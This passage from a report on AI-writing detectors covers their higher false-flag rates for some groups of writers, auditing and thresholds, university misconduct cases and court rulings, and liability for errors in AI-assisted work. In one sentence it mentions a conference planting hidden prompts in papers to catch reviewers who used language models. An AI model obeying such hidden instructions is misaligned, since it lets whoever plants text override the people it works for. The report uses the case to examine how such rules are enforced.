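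A learner who pays for editing can therefore raise or lower her risk of being flagged, depending on which detector her university uses. Using AI for the same purpose is riskier with recent detectors. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which detectors marked 75 to 85 per cent of letters to a dermatology journal as AI-generated after AI had improved only their readability. This happened whether the writers were American or from three Asian countries where English is not the main language. So even a detector that treats both groups identically will flag more second-language writers if more of them use AI to correct their English.

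### Which explanation fits best

Non-native status alone explains the results poorly. Learners were much more likely than native speakers to be falsely flagged in the 2023 experiment, slightly more likely with most detectors in the American essays, and at no clear disadvantage in the GRE or Czech tests. How typical the writing is explains more, because typicality depends on both vocabulary and mistakes, and it also accounts for the results for formal native writers. But it can't explain everything, because MAGE rated manuscripts as less likely to be AI-written after editors polished them.

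Detector scores also depend on the kind of writing. Kirichenko had AI models write Russian texts for the same task under different instructions, from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical signs of AI. Changing the instructions shifted the scores of all four detection methods, though not all in the same direction. People also write under different instructions, so a consultant who must follow a house style may get a different score from a colleague who writes freely, whatever their first languages.

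Text length may explain part of the gap for learners. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Learners who write more slowly may hand in shorter essays, which detectors judge less reliably.

The quality of the detector probably matters most. A detector that flags almost no human text can't flag many learners, unless they are a very small share of the writers. In the American essays, the better detectors were generally less biased, and the open RoBERTa detector was unusable in the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Park and colleagues. Most likely, weak detectors rely on how typical the prose is, so they wrongly flag people who write typical prose, whether because their vocabulary is small or because their style is formal.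 Nobody has yet tested this by varying first language, formality, length and detector quality in one experiment.

### Groups with little data

The evidence on autistic writers consists mainly of personal accounts, such as that of a professor wrongly accused of using AI to write emails. Chambers and Kelley looked for a pattern in about 60,000 Reddit posts, comparing 13 forums for autistic people with 12 general forums. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. When they cut all the posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent.

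The difference is statistically significant but amounts to five extra wrong flags per 1,000 posts. The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, so predictability doesn't explain the difference. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum. Some posts date from after the release of ChatGPT, so a few of the flags may have been correct. The result is weak evidence about current detectors, which nobody seems to have tested on writers known to be autistic.

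*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more groups than any of the other studies. Its dataset has 208,166 pairs of texts, each with a human original and an AI version, across 41 categories of writer or text, including disability, age, dialect and political leaning. The researchers work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly, which has its own detector. They tested four open detectors and found large differences. Desklib's recall (the share of relevant texts that a detector identifies correctly) was 0.77 for pupils learning English and 0.85 for other pupils. For short informal texts, it was 0.20 in African American English and 0.35 in standard American English.

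It is unclear what these figures mean for false accusations. The paper states that it evaluated only human-written texts and treats low recall as human writing mistaken for AI. On that reading, Desklib wrongly flagged 23 per cent of learners' essays. But the paper also reports precision figures below 1, which would be impossible if every text had the same correct label. The results are good evidence that performance varies between groups, though weaker evidence about which writers risk being falsely accused.

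Data on Native American pupils are limited. Basu and colleagues had 184 essays by these pupils, and Desklib's recall for them was 0.65, the lowest for any racial group. Stowe and colleagues had 208, partly from the same source, and found no significant difference for any of their 16 detectors, but they warn that their sample was too small to rule out bias.

Other groups are missing or badly defined. The American essay collections record gender only as male or female, and the disability category doesn't distinguish dyslexia from a physical impairment. There is hardly any independent evidence about office workers or about how commercial detectors treat different groups.

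Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and twice as many Black teenagers said so as White or Latino ones. But most detectors in the American essay study flagged Black pupils' essays less often than other pupils' essays. If both results are right, the extra accusations probably come from whom teachers suspect or whose work they choose to check, rather than from the software.

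### What a gap does to the meaning of a flag

Suppose the 1,000 essays in the earlier example, including the 100 that AI wrote, all came from native speakers at one school. The school also has 1,000 essays from learners, and AI wrote 100 of those too. The detector again catches 90 of the AI essays, but it flags 8 per cent of the essays that learners wrote themselves, compared with 1 per cent for native speakers.

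| | Native speakers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Probability that a flag is right | 91% | 56% |

Flags are about 90 per cent reliable for native speakers, but nearly half of the learners' flagged essays are their own work, so a teacher who trusts every flag equally will badly misjudge the learners.

An overall false positive rate can hide a difference between groups. If the school has 9,000 essays from native speakers and 1,000 from learners, the same detector wrongly flags 81 honest essays by native speakers and 72 by learners. The overall rate is only 1.7 per cent (153 of 9,000 honest essays), but learners write a tenth of all the essays and almost half of those wrongly flagged.

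The more learners use AI, the more likely a flag on a learner's essay is to be correct. If AI wrote 30 per cent of learners' essays, for example, 83 per cent of the flags on them would be correct. However, an honest learner would still run an 8 per cent risk of a false accusation, eight times that of an honest native speaker, because that risk does not depend on how many other learners use AI.

### How to audit a detector

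The consulting firm can measure these rates on its archive from before 2022, and a school could use handwritten exams, as Waked and colleagues did. The texts should resemble those the firm will check, and the groups' texts should be similar in type and length. Otherwise the firm will repeat the mistake of comparing TOEFL candidates with eighth-graders.

Researchers comparing detector error rates should ask writers about their language background instead of guessing. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) criticise the study of dermatology letters for using an American affiliation as a sign of native English, since many researchers at American institutions grew up elsewhere.

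The firm then runs the detector at the setting it plans to use and counts the wrong flags separately for each group. If a group has no wrong flags in n texts, the upper limit on its true rate of wrong flags is still about 3 divided by n, because at that rate n independent texts would all pass only about 5 per cent of the time. For 160 texts the limit is 1.9 per cent. Suppose the audit gave the following results.

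| Group | Reports tested | Wrongly flagged | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Second-language writers | 160 | 0 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Staff who say they are autistic | 30 | 0 | 0% | about 10% |

The detector made mistakes only with native speakers, but the firm knows least about how accurate it is for autistic staff, so it would be wrong to announce that the detector is safest for them.

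Several texts by one author provide less evidence than the same number by different authors. In Epoch AI's test, if a detector always classified an author's five passages the same way, the upper limit on its error rate would be 3 per cent instead of 0.6. For scientific writing alone, with 33 authors, it would be 9 per cent. The correct limits lie somewhere between these and the ones that treat every passage as independent. The simplest solution is to use one text per author.

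Smaller differences between groups take more texts to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 1 and 8 per cent, the firm needs roughly 130 texts per group. For a gap between 1 and 2 per cent it needs about 2,300, which few firms have. Several employers or universities could pool their results, as long as they used the same version of the detector. Epoch AI notes that companies can update detectors without notice, so an audit also needs repeating.

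If the firm allows employees to polish their writing with AI, it should run a second audit on texts polished this way. A detector can pass an audit of unaided writing and still flag the employees who most often need help with their English.

### Whether to set a different threshold for each group

If the audit finds a gap, the school in the earlier example could raise the threshold for learners until it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of them too, but it would then miss more of their AI-written essays. Or it could apply the stricter threshold to everyone. Suppose the stricter threshold catches 70 per cent of AI essays in both groups and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest native speakers.

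| Policy | AI essays caught, native speakers | AI essays caught, learners | Honest native speakers flagged | Honest learners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lenient threshold for all | 90 | 90 | 9 | 72 |
| Stricter threshold for learners only | 90 | 70 | 9 | 9 |
| Same strict threshold for all | 70 | 70 | 1 | 9 |

The argument for separate thresholds is that honest writers in both groups then face the same risk of false accusation, while the school still catches most AI essays by native speakers. If a false accusation is much worse than a missed AI essay, equalising that risk matters more than equalising the chance of catching dishonest writers.

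But the school would have to ask students whether they are learners, and some would have a reason to lie. Learners who cheat would be less likely to be caught than native speakers who cheat, and native speakers could reasonably resent that. The evidence on formal prose also suggests that "learner" is the wrong category. A learner who makes many mistakes would get leniency she may not need, while a native speaker with a very formal style would get none. Finally, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of a group depends on the group's few highest scores, so with 160 texts, one or two unusual essays would determine it.

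A strict threshold for everyone avoids the personal questions and produces the fewest false accusations. In this example, it causes the detector to miss 20 AI essays among the native speakers, and honest learners still face a higher risk than honest native speakers. It also doesn't work for every detector, since GPTZero gave some human passages near-maximum scores in the test by Jabarian and Imas.

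Setting thresholds by type of text is probably better than setting them by type of person. A university could set one for thesis abstracts and another for reflective essays, using older examples of each. This needs no personal information and deals directly with formal style. Smirnov notes that organisations with their own detectors can recalibrate them this way on formal human writing, but that users of public detectors often can't. The method can't help a writer whose prose is unusually predictable for its type, so the university would still need to compare a flagged essay with the student's earlier work.

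## Deciding an academic misconduct case

After an essay is flagged, the university still has to decide whether the student cheated. It has to establish which rule she may have broken and whether that rule was clear. Then it weighs the original evidence against whatever she can show in reply and applies a standard of proof. If it finds that she cheated, it chooses a penalty and offers an appeal.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, has published evidence of how universities get these steps wrong. On 15 July 2025 it released summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. Six cases can't show how often universities make such mistakes, and the accompanying guidance, *Casework note*, says that few students complain to the OIA about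 AI.

### The rule and the charge

The OIA expects universities to make clear which uses of AI they accept, for each module if necessary, and to tell accused students in writing what they are suspected of and why. Rules often cause problems when students get ordinary help with language. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who got a mark of zero after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The student had used Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university rejected the appeal without properly considering that explanation. Grammarly can generate text as well as correct spelling, so a student's admission of using it is very weak evidence of misconduct.

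Students don't all have the same rule in mind. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Just over a third agreed that their university encouraged them to use AI, and just over a third disagreed. Fifteen per cent thought it acceptable to put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, and 12 per cent had done so at least once, up from 3 per cent in 2024. Some courses now permit this, so not all of the 12 per cent were cheating.

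A rule about disclosure is easier to enforce than a rule about authorship. One university required students to declare any AI use on a form. A student used AI for a dissertation, did not declare it, and then told examiners about it in an oral examination. The student received a mark of zero, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint. The university did not need a detector to prove the offence because the student had answered a question honestly. Someone who lied on the form and in the examination might not have been caught.

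### The evidence that starts a case

A case can begin with a detector's score, a marker's suspicion, or an oddity such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In each case, the OIA says the university has to prove the charge. The university should also give the student all the evidence before any meeting, including the detector's report. In the Grammarly case, the university shared none.

At another university, Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment, and the misconduct panel recorded that she had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA found that, in the transcript, she had said only that she used Google to look up synonyms. The university's own procedure said it would ask for notes and drafts, but it hadn't considered any. It also hadn't considered whether the detector might be less reliable for a non-native writer. The OIA partly upheld the complaint,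 but accepted a separate finding that a tutor had given the student too much help.

False references seem like better evidence than an AI detector's score, since a person who misremembers a source usually gets a year or a page number wrong and doesn't invent a plausible title. But false references may show only that AI compiled the bibliography. One postgraduate accused on this basis produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university found against the student and gave no adequate reason for rejecting that evidence. After the OIA raised this, the university offered to reconsider the case.

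Hao describes a kind of software evidence that a student can answer. For an exam with a few fixed questions, the examiners generate a large pool of AI essays, perhaps 200 for each question, and look for passages in a student's answer that closely match one of them. Both sides can read the matching passages, whereas a percentage gives the student nothing specific to dispute. Hao says the method is practical only when the questions are few and known in advance. A panel would also need to know how closely honest answers match the pool, which it could find out from scripts that predate ChatGPT.

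### One flagged essay in numbers

Suppose a detector flags an essay by Daniela, a first-year student whose first language is Portuguese. AI writes 10 per cent of the essays at her university, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. It wrongly flags 8 per cent of the essays that learners of English write themselves. The flag on her essay then has a 56 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example of a school.

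Odds make it easier to add more evidence. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a weight, which is the share of students with AI-written essays who show that evidence, divided by the share of honest students who do. The flag's weight is 90 divided by 8, or 11.25, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1.25 to 1. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

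| Evidence against Daniela | Honest students with this evidence | Students whose essay AI wrote | Weight | Probability that AI wrote her essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| The detector flags the essay | 8 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 11.25 | 56% |
| She has no drafts | 40 in 100 | 80 in 100 | 2 | 71% |
| She explains the essay poorly in an oral examination | 15 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 4 | 91% |

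If she has drafts and explains the essay well, the same arithmetic brings the probability down to 16 per cent.

Missing drafts are weak evidence of misconduct because many honest students overwrite a single file. They would be much stronger evidence if the course had told everyone to write in an online document that saves its history. Perhaps 5 in 100 honest students would then have no history, compared with 50 in 100 dishonest students, so the missing history would have a weight of 10 instead of 2. The university can strengthen this evidence by asking students to keep a history before they start writing, but it gains nothing by demanding one afterwards.

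English and Welsh universities decide such cases on the balance of probability, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. Taken literally, that standard lets a panel find Daniela guilty on the flag alone, since the flag makes the probability of misconduct 56 per cent, even though 44 of every 100 students in her position would be innocent.

These probabilities also depend on how many other students use AI. If AI writes 3 per cent of essays, all three pieces of evidence raise the probability to only 74 per cent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a study of applications to an American master's programme, found that 69 per cent of international applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a detector labelled AI-written. A panel that started from 69 per cent would think Daniela probably guilty before reading her work.

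It's difficult to judge individuals using probabilities. Without a base rate, a panel can't tell how likely a flagged student is to have cheated, but it's unfair to convict her because her classmates cheat. One option is to assume a deliberately low base rate and ask whether the evidence about her own essay is strong enough to overcome it. Some guilty students would escape, as they do under any rule that protects innocent ones.

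### How an oral examination can mislead

The table assumes that only 15 in 100 honest students explain their essays poorly. Daniela has to explain hers in her second language, in front of people who suspect her, possibly months after she wrote it. If 40 in 100 honest learners and 70 in 100 of those who used AI do badly under those conditions, the weight falls from 4 to 1.75 and the final probability from 91 to 81 per cent.

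Even 81 per cent may be too high, because the flag and the poor answers, like two detectors' errors, may not be independent. A small English vocabulary could both set off the detector and make her answers halting. If half of the honest learners whom the detector flags do badly in the examination, the weight of the poor answers is only 1.4.

Examiners who have seen the score may also take an ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt. In the studies of credit, observers who couldn't see who had done what relied on their expectations, and these examiners are in a similar position. The panel that treated a search for synonyms as a confession did so even though it had a full transcript.

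The student in the Grammarly case said the delay had affected their recall. The OIA criticised the university for relying only on the oral examination, and for asking about the subject but not how the student had worked. Its guidance says examiners should usually allow for the time that has passed. Universities could also offer written questions to students who find interviews hard because of a disability or limited English.

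A more demanding safeguard would be to also give oral examinations to a few students whose essays were not flagged, using examiners who don't know which students were flagged. This would show how often honest students do badly, and it would make an invitation to an examination less of an accusation.

### The penalty and the appeal

The OIA expects a panel to explain its penalty and say why nothing lighter would do. In the summaries, universities often gave no such explanation. One imposed a mark of zero and capped the reassessment at a bare pass without saying why. The OIA also considers it good practice to respond to a minor or first offence by teaching the student instead of punishing them.

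That student has autism. Detection software had already flagged an earlier essay, and the university had agreed that the student hadn't used AI. The second time, the panel rightly read the essay and compared it with the student's other work, but it didn't share all of this comparison with the student or properly consider the student's plans and notes. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

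Giving a light penalty because the panel is only fairly sure of guilt is a poor compromise, since it punishes an innocent student and is too lenient on a guilty one. But a wrongful conviction does more harm when the penalty is heavier. If a panel convicts 100 students when it is 80 per cent sure of each, it will wrongly convict about 20. Having to take a three-hour course would be regrettable for those students, but expulsion would mean losing their degrees. So panels have good reason to want more certainty before expelling someone, even where the formal standard is the same.

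An appeal can correct these mistakes only if someone new reviews the substance of the case. The university in the Grammarly case dismissed the student's appeal, saying that "the grounds had not been met". A student can't tell from that which argument failed or why.

### Two students who went to court

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it 100 per cent AI-generated. His professor reported him and recommended a short course on academic integrity. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors that both gave the essay a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written.

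Marber (2026) recounts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the university's integrity officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and advised him to contest the charge. Each seems to have thought the other was deciding the case. Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused the appeal.

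On 28 January 2026 Judge Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Her reasons were that the professor's email undermined the charge, Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser, the officer had ignored his evidence, and an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a real appeal. She did not rule on whether Newby had used AI.

Newby's two detector results were probably weak evidence, for the same reasons as Adelphi's single result. But a university that relies on one detector has little basis for refusing to consider others. Newby's only penalty was a workshop, and few students could afford a case like his, which his mother told Newsday cost the family a six-figure sum.

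Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, had far more at stake, and lost. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that in August 2024 he took an eight-hour qualifying exam whose instructions banned "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools". Four graders suspected him of using AI, and one ran the questions through an AI program and got answers comparable to his.

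Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that Yang had an advocate at the hearing that followed, presented exhibits and could cross-examine witnesses. The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI, and expelled him. It based its finding on irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and did not rely on AI-detection evidence. A vice provost upheld the expulsion on appeal, according to State of Minnesota's *Haishan Yang vs University of Minnesota*.

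A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's comparison of the two students' cases, says the judge found that detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal satisfied due process. The Minnesota Court of Appeals also ruled for the university on 2 February 2026. Yang complained that he got a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court noted that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months.

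The courts reviewed how the universities had reached their decisions. The Minnesota court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, a much easier test for a university to pass than proving its case again. The court accepted the graders' confidence that they could recognise AI writing, an ability that varied greatly between readers in the test by Russell and colleagues. Comparing Yang's answers with a chatbot's is sensible, but they also need to be compared with other candidates' answers, because correct answers to a technical question tend to be similar.

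### When unequal errors become a legal problem

A false accusation can expose a university to a legal claim even if its detector treats every group alike. Students in England have a contract with their university, which may breach that contract if it ignores its own disciplinary procedure. American public universities owe students due process. In New York, a court can annul a private university's decision if the university didn't substantially comply with its own rules, as happened to Adelphi. California requires private schools to provide "fair procedure", according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*.

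Unequal error rates may also make the use of a detector discriminatory. Under Britain's Equality Act, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts people of a particular nationality or ethnic or national origin at a disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. First language isn't a protected characteristic, but it is closely tied to national origin. Using a detector that wrongly flags 8 per cent of learners of English and 1 per cent of native speakers would seem to create such a disadvantage. The university would then have to justify using it, which would be hard if a less biased product was available or if the university had treated scores as proof. Disabled students also have a right to reasonable adjustments, which might include a written alternative to an oral examination.

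A student who claims that the detector is biased will have trouble proving it, because she knows only about her own flag and the university may never have compared the detector's error rates across groups. An audit could give her the best evidence for her claim, but a university that avoids auditing for that reason will have no evidence with which to defend the detector.

American law is less helpful to her. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded education, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, individuals suing under it have had to prove intentional discrimination. A gap in error rates alone is unlikely to prove that. Yang complained to Minnesota's human rights department of discrimination based on his national origin, as Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion* reports.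 In his court case, the appeal judges said he had not shown that the people who decided his misconduct case were biased.

The European Union's AI Act classes some educational uses of AI as high-risk, including systems meant for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" and systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A detector that checks exam answers could well fall under the first description. An essay written at home over three weeks is less clearly a test, and estimating who wrote a text is less clearly an evaluation of what the student learned. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. A university might argue that its detector qualifies, but the argument would be weak if panels usually followed the detector's score.

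If a detector is high-risk, its maker and the university both have duties, including human oversight and telling students that the system is in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University was among the first to drop Turnitin's detector. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, repeats the university's reasoning. Vanderbilt had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This assumes that people wrote nearly all of the 75,000, which was reasonable for papers from before ChatGPT. At a rate of 0.1 per cent the figure would be 75, so the argument depends on the false positive rate, which varies greatly between products.

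*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that UCLA and UC San Diego switched off AI detection in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Aformeziem says British universities have not followed, and wants British universities to stop using detectors as their main evidence until someone has independently validated the products. The OIA has not gone that far, but it tells panels to understand the software's strengths and limits, weigh it against other evidence, and consider whether it might be biased against disabled students or people writing in a second language. Steptoe similarly advises American universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student.

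Fear of these tools extends beyond the students they flag. In the HEPI survey, 42 per cent said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. One student who had never used AI for an assignment described a "constant worry" about detection, and another avoided certain words. In a different survey, 75 per cent of AI-using students reported significant stress about false flags, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*. Studiosity, which sells study support to universities and has an interest in the result, commissioned that survey.

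### Whether universities should use detectors at all

One argument for detectors is that they protect students who follow the rules. Some students in the HEPI survey complained that classmates were using AI to write essays and "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". If a university can't detect this, honest students are graded against work written by AI, and employers eventually distrust everyone's degree.

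The study of admissions essays, which covers 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, shows how common rule-breaking can become when nobody checks. The programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but it ran no detector. In 2025, GPTZero labelled at least one essay by 56 per cent of applicants as AI-written. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged 0.8 per cent and Pangram 0.3 per cent, even though each person had submitted about five essays. The researchers found no sign that GPTZero was more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but the applications from before ChatGPT are still a fair test of it.

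Five admissions officers each judged essays from a set of 100, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, about a third were by humans. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for the essays' quality and whether AI had written them. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, applicants' chance of admission was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay they submitted, compared with otherwise similar applicants. A typical AI user submitted two or three such essays, so their chance was about 3.5 points lower. The researchers can't rule out that the AI users differed in some way the files didn't record.

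The AI users in this programme don't seem to have gained an advantage over honest applicants on average, although their essays were better. Honest applicants whose essays happened to sound like AI have the most reason to complain, because they may have lost marks without any charge, evidence or appeal. This is probably the best argument for detectors, since teachers and admissions officers will have suspicions anyway and a good detector is more accurate than most of these people. A university that switches its detector off without changing anything else leaves those suspicions in place and makes them harder to challenge.

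Inaccuracy is a weaker objection to AI detectors than it was in 2023, at least for the best products and for essays written entirely by AI. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a flag can be more reliable than many witnesses.

But the university usually doesn't know whether the 0.1 per cent applies to this student, with her level of English, her subject and her editing tools. The student can't find out either, and she can't learn why the software gave her work its score. Most rules also allow some help from AI, and Gehring and Paaßen conclude that detectors can't reliably enforce such rules. Detectors mostly catch careless students, because those who disguise AI text are more likely to get away with it. These objections would remain even if the average error rate fell further, so a score should never be enough for a conviction.

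The main alternative is to change the assessment, for example with staged drafts, supervised writing or a short conversation about every essay. Aformeziem accepts that all of these take more staff time, and that universities turned to detection software for this reason. For a module with 300 students, a 20-minute conversation with each would take one examiner 100 hours. Talking to a random 30 would take 10 hours, and a detector could add a few more names to the list. If the examiners didn't know which names came from the detector, Daniela would face the same questions as everyone else on the list, and the examiners could not hold the flag against her.

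## Deciding who is liable for harm from joint work

Adelphi and Minnesota had to establish whether a student had broken a rule, but nobody disputes that the storage temperature in the analyst's report was wrong. Suppose the shipment it ruined was worth 100,000 euros. The grocery chain wants its money back, but the AI assistant that drafted the temperature figure has no money to repay it.

The law usually holds whoever signs, publishes or acts on a piece of work responsible for it, whatever tools they used. People harmed by the work therefore have someone to pursue, but the final cost can move from the analyst to her employer and occasionally to the company that developed the assistant.

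### Signing the work

Journals don't list AI systems as authors because an author must be able to answer for the work. An author who copies a chatbot's error therefore can't share the blame with the chatbot as a co-author. Copyright law in the United States protects only what a human created, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an AI system cannot be the author of a registered work. A person who uses AI can own the parts she wrote, selected or arranged herself, but owning a text doesn't determine who is liable for harm it causes.

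Companies that publish an AI system's words are in a similar position to authors. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

Courts have enforced the rule most visibly against people who cite cases that a language model invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to an analysis by Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells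 legal data. A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Most of the Americans were representing themselves, but 587 entries involved lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 14 of these from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. About a fifth recorded a professional sanction. Just over a quarter recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so the totals can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless.

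Judges have been harsher on lawyers who tried to avoid responsibility. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer found the false citations before his hearing, didn't tell the court, and then blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

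Under this rule, a court seldom needs to know what the AI did. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for 466 of the 587 American lawyers. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer said that she had not used generative AI to write that part and couldn't explain the citations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the cases came from. The court removed the citations, referred her for possible discipline, and said that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

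Ye describes an institution that punished the use of AI instead. In 2026 ICML, a machine learning conference, banned language models from one group of peer reviews and used hidden prompts to catch offenders. It then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the ban. A reviewer could break such a rule even if she understood and could defend every criticism, whereas the Nebraska court is unlikely to punish a lawyer who checks her citations.

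Paying for a specialised product doesn't transfer the duty to its maker. In another American case, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers, and the court said the risk of errors remained. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that, like CoCounsel, look up real documents before answering.

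Sanctions punish the person who signed the work, but they don't necessarily compensate the person harmed, and they can harm someone else, such as the signer's client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A client who loses a case this way has to sue the lawyer to recover anything. The grocery chain now has the same kind of claim against the consulting firm.

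### How the bill moves

Details vary between countries, but the chain would probably start with its contract. The firm promised to prepare its advice with reasonable care, and the chain doesn't need to know which employee or software produced the figure. Many consulting contracts cap what the firm will pay. If this one caps it at the firm's fee, the chain may recover much less than 100,000 euros.

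The chain could also claim that the analyst was negligent. It would have to show that she owed it a duty of care, that she was less careful than a reasonable analyst would have been, and that this caused the loss. Using an assistant is neither careless in itself nor an excuse. If she could have checked the dozen storage temperatures in 24 minutes, most courts would find that she was not careful enough. Causation would also be easy to show, because the chain would have stored the product correctly if she had corrected the figure.

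The firm would still pay, because an employer is normally liable for negligence that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This usually holds even if the firm had banned AI assistants, because she was still doing her job, though by a forbidden method. The firm may also be at fault, for example if it gave her three reports to finish by Friday. Some legal systems let an employer recover part of the money from the employee, though many allow this only for serious fault. A freelancer would face the whole claim alone.

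A court may then reduce the award. If the warehouse staff ignored the correct temperature on the product's packaging, the court might find the chain 20 per cent at fault and award it 80,000 euros.

The firm or the chain might try to recover money from the assistant's developer, but business terms often disclaim the accuracy of the output and limit what the developer owes. JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A negligence claim would have to show that the developer was careless in designing, testing or describing the assistant, which is difficult without access to its records. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that opaque systems also make causation hard to prove, and that traditional medical law places liability on the clinician.

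| Claim | Who pays | What the chain must show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The consulting firm | The firm broke its promise to take care | Good, up to any cap |
| Negligence by the analyst | The firm, as her employer | She was careless and this caused the loss | Good if the figure was easy to check |
| Negligence by the developer | The developer | The developer was careless and this caused the loss | Poor without the developer's records |
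| Defective product under the new EU rules | The developer | A defect caused the loss | None, because the chain is a company |

### The new EU rules on defective products

Under product liability, unlike negligence, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Developers release new models so often that most AI systems in use will probably soon fall under the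 new rules.

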